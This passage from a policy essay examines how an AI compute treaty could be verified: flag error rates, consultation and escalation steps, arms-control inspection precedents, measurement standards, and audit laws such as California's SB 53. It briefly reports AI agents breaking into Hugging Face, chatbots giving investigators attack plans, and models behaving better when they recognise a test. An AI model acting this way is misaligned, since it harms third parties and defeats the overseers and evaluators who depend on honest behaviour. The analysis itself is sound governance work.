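| Honest | 950 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 64 |

45 ÷ 64 ≈ 70 per cent.

So 30 per cent of the flags are false, even though the test is wrong about only 2 per cent of honest companies. If only 1 per cent of companies were cheating, 69 per cent of the flags would be false. A country with 100 clusters that all obey the rule would still receive about eight flags a year if the secretariat tested each cluster every quarter. A government that made a public accusation each time would soon cause the treaty to collapse.

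Asking flagged companies for an explanation takes little effort and makes the remaining flags more reliable. If nine in ten honest companies can explain a flag, and only one in five cheats can invent an explanation that passes, the remaining flags are 36 cheats and about two honest companies. The share of flags that are real rises from 70 to 95 per cent, but the inspectorate wrongly clears nine cheats.

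Treaties give states a way to settle doubts privately before anyone makes an accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer another member's request for clarification. Baker and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Krass, who recommended a permanent commission of experts for "dealing promptly and objectively with any ambiguities, misunderstandings or technical violations". Privacy matters because a leaked false alarm would help domestic opponents of an agreement, who, War on the Rocks warns, can use any remaining uncertainty to demand still more assurance.

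Consultation also warns a violator that it is under scrutiny. In ten days it could move a model to another building, but it could not alter records without detection if the verifier already holds their hashes. The earlier a treaty requires companies to hand over hashes, the less the warning helps a violator.

If the reply doesn't settle the matter, Baker and colleagues list four further steps, each harsher than the one before:

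- In a focused investigation, the verifier applies its usual methods more heavily to the suspicious site, for example by sampling more chips, segments or employees. This costs both sides time, which gives the inspected party a reason to keep its records tidy.
- More intrusive verification lets tests return more information or lets people read the declarations. The inspected party's own staff would go first, and inspectors might eventually read its code, at which point the company has lost its confidentiality.
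- A precautionary pause turns off some or all of the suspect's clusters while the investigation continues. At $2 per chip-hour, pausing the provider's three clusters for the 25 days from inspection to finding would cost $36 million. It would also do nothing about a model that has already left the building.
- A partial penalty, or one imposed with some probability, deters a party that would otherwise commit many small and doubtful violations that add up to a large one.

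The focused investigation will add little unless it uses a different kind of evidence. If the 64 flagged companies took a second, independent test with the same error rates, it would flag about 40 cheats and, on average, fewer than one honest company. But an honest company with a faulty power meter will fail a second test that relies on the same meter. If half of the honest companies among the 64 failed again for the original reason, only 81 per cent of the companies still flagged would be cheats.

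### How past treaties organised inspection

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used it in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* to compare who does the inspecting. Institutions supplied the inspectors for 47.4 per cent of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties and 4.9 per cent in bilateral treaties, where the two states inspected each other 95 per cent of the time.

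Those percentages fit a split of 61 bilateral and 38 multilateral mechanisms. If that is the split, only three bilateral mechanisms used an institution, so a joint US-Chinese secretariat would have few precedents. The usual arrangement between two rivals is closer to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Under that treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

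The database also contains ten clauses that forbid a state from interfering with the other state's satellites and similar means of surveillance, and seven that forbid concealment. All seventeen are in bilateral treaties. In an AI treaty, such clauses would make it a violation to hide a cluster's heat from infrared cameras, whatever the cluster was doing. Concealment of this kind would be much easier to prove than an undeclared training run.

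According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year in more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility, and the OPCW has an inspection staff of about 100. If 4 million chips were held in clusters of 10,000, there would be 400 sites to inspect, and visiting each as often as the IAEA does would take about 920 visits a year. With clusters of 1,000, it would take about 9,200 visits, three times the IAEA's total.

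Staffing could be harder than travel. The same paper estimates that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at frontier companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years of service, so it already loses experienced people.

Proposals for governing frontier AI are starting to appear, including Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026). Andersson Sundén and colleagues sketch a new multilateral organisation that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring. It would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with measurements that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit sites on a routine schedule, in response to anomalies, or when member states requested it. The emphasis on monitoring follows a pattern in the treaties, where institutional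 inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

The proposal's third layer is an automatic right of challenge. An anomaly in the computing data would trigger a challenge inspection without any state having to make an accusation. That would fix a weakness in the chemical weapons regime, where states tend not to request a challenge inspection of a country that a great power protects. But if the trigger had the error rates in the example above, a fully compliant country with 100 clusters would face eight challenge inspections a year. An automatic request for clarification would keep most of the benefit with far less friction.

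### What a common standard would add

The cycle depends on both sides measuring the same thing. Suppose a run takes 9e24 FLOP by the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, but the training program recalculates its intermediate results instead of storing them. The chips then do another 2 FLOP per parameter for every token, which brings the total to 1.2e25. If the threshold lies between these totals, one state could report that the run was below it and the other that it was above, and both would have counted correctly. A standard would specify which count applies before a dispute arose over a particular run.

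Agreed tests are further off. The United States reviews some models before release under a framework whose benchmarks are classified, and Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* asks how developers can know what makes a model subject to review. It suggests keeping the tests for dangerous abilities secret but publishing the compute or capability level that triggers them. Rivals could do the same, though each would want to see the other's tests before accepting the results. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called on developers to adopt common benchmarks, including perplexity, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

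A standard can also state how large an error the parties will tolerate. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job in chip-hours and submit the log to auditors. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. For a 10,000-chip cluster, 6 per cent of the computation done in 90 days is 1.9e24 FLOP. The hidden computation on five such clusters could total 9.3e24 FLOP, just under the example threshold, and a sixth cluster would take it over. For a country with hundreds of clusters, the standard would need a much smaller error or a higher threshold.

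### Who would write it

Demand for a common standard is growing. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that companies that audit AI want a globally recognised benchmark, but none exists. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that countries and American states still disagree on definitions and scope, the kind of detail that has delayed legislation before.

ISO and IEC are the obvious candidates to write the standard, because they already have committees on AI, and both the United States and China take part in them. A treaty could use their logging standard as its basic format. But companies supply many of the experts, the drafts leave most choices to the system's owner, and the work is slow. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a standard could be out of date before it is published.

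A treaty secretariat could revise its tests much faster and would learn from each inspection which ones were failing. It could also keep some of them secret. But it won't exist until there is a treaty, so governments would sign without knowing how anyone would measure their compliance. An organisation that both writes and applies a test may also be slow to admit that its results lead to false accusations.

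If the two rivals wrote the standard jointly, each could attack the other's proposals before agreeing to them, which is the best evidence that a hostile state will accept the results. But each could also veto a revision that threatened to expose it, and other countries with many chips would have had no say.

Regroup Playbook recommends learning from civil aviation, where a UN agency sets rules that states apply at home, and the rules have kept up with the move from propeller planes to jets. But airlines gain by complying because they want to land in other countries, while a company that trains a secret model gains by breaking the rules.

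Dividing the work looks more practical than giving it all to one body. ISO and IEC could define the fields and formats, which aren't very controversial. The rival governments would have to negotiate the tests and tolerances themselves, since these determine who gets caught. The secretariat could then adjust the tests within limits both governments had set.

### What domestic audits have shown so far

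California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI, is just over a year old. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, by default every three months, send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes that they must also describe the role of outside evaluators "if any", so they need not use any. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or a company's compliance with its own framework.

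California's SB 53 doesn't say how anyone would discover a false statement. A legislative analysis from the California Assembly says the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and the state's first public summary of serious incidents isn't due until 2027.

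*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable to the law, which it describes as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. But the report concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

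Experience so far fits the critics' description. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the July 2026 attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had made the break-in public, so no auditor had to find it.

California's government has since recommended a much stricter system, which Wiblin supports. State-licensed evaluators would have full access to each large developer, and the state would see their unredacted findings. Companies would have to report most incidents within two days instead of 15. They would also have to prove that they comply, and a court could stop a company from developing models further until it did. None of this is law, and Wiblin says there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every company in depth.

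Putting the burden of proof on the company would change the outcome of ambiguous cases under a treaty too. If the secretariat had to prove a violation, the provider in the example could have stopped at its first answer. If the inspected party had to prove its innocence, an honest company that had lost its repair records would be found in violation. A reasonable compromise would require the inspected party to explain a discrepancy and the secretariat to prove anything that leads to a penalty.

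Illinois has a framework similar to California's, but Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028, so it has no results yet. The White House accord of September 2026 describes four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors who receive the auditors' reports. The National Law Review points out that the accord sets no auditor qualifications or testing methods and doesn't require companies to publish the results. The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit.

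In a paper on auditing frontier AI, Brundage (2026) finds that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. These laws and pledges haven't yet changed that. They contain procedures that a treaty drafter can borrow, but no figures for how often an auditor catches a false record.

### Records of a model and its behaviour

Even if the secretariat confirms that a company declared its training run, trained on the data it named and used the model only as it said, the model might still help a terrorist or attack another company's servers. Training records show how a developer made a model, and usage logs show what it has done so far, but neither predicts what it will do.

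*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market filing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". It also describes a test in which investigators from the US Government Accountability Office pretended to be planning attacks. In less than 12 hours, four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, each gave them usable plans for bombing a target and attacking the power grid. Better records of how those models were trained wouldn't have changed their answers.

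This objection matters less than it seems to for the example rule, which requires warning of large training runs, because a state can comply fully while building a dangerous model. The objection is much stronger against a treaty that makes release depend on safety. Inspectors would then have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that some older inspection procedures never required such judgments.

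Governments may nevertheless want such a treaty, because the companies' proposals are moving towards one. OpenAI wants the first of its industry-wide thresholds to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that governments be able to block models that fail independent tests, and that outside evaluators work inside companies with "employee-like access" (summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

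Tests of behaviour need records too. A safety test is evidence about one set of weights, so an inspectorate can apply the result to the product only if the logged hashes show that the company deployed the checkpoint the evaluator tested.

Knowing which model was tested doesn't make the test stronger. If a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate on such requests is below about 0.3 per cent. Attackers will choose requests that the testers didn't think of, and a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than afterwards.

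The same weights can also behave differently if a customer gives them new instructions, connects them to an email system or switches off a safeguard. The log therefore has to record which configuration was tested, as well as which weights, for each result. In the bank's case, a test of the model with the €10,000 approval rule in force would be weak evidence of what the agent does without it.
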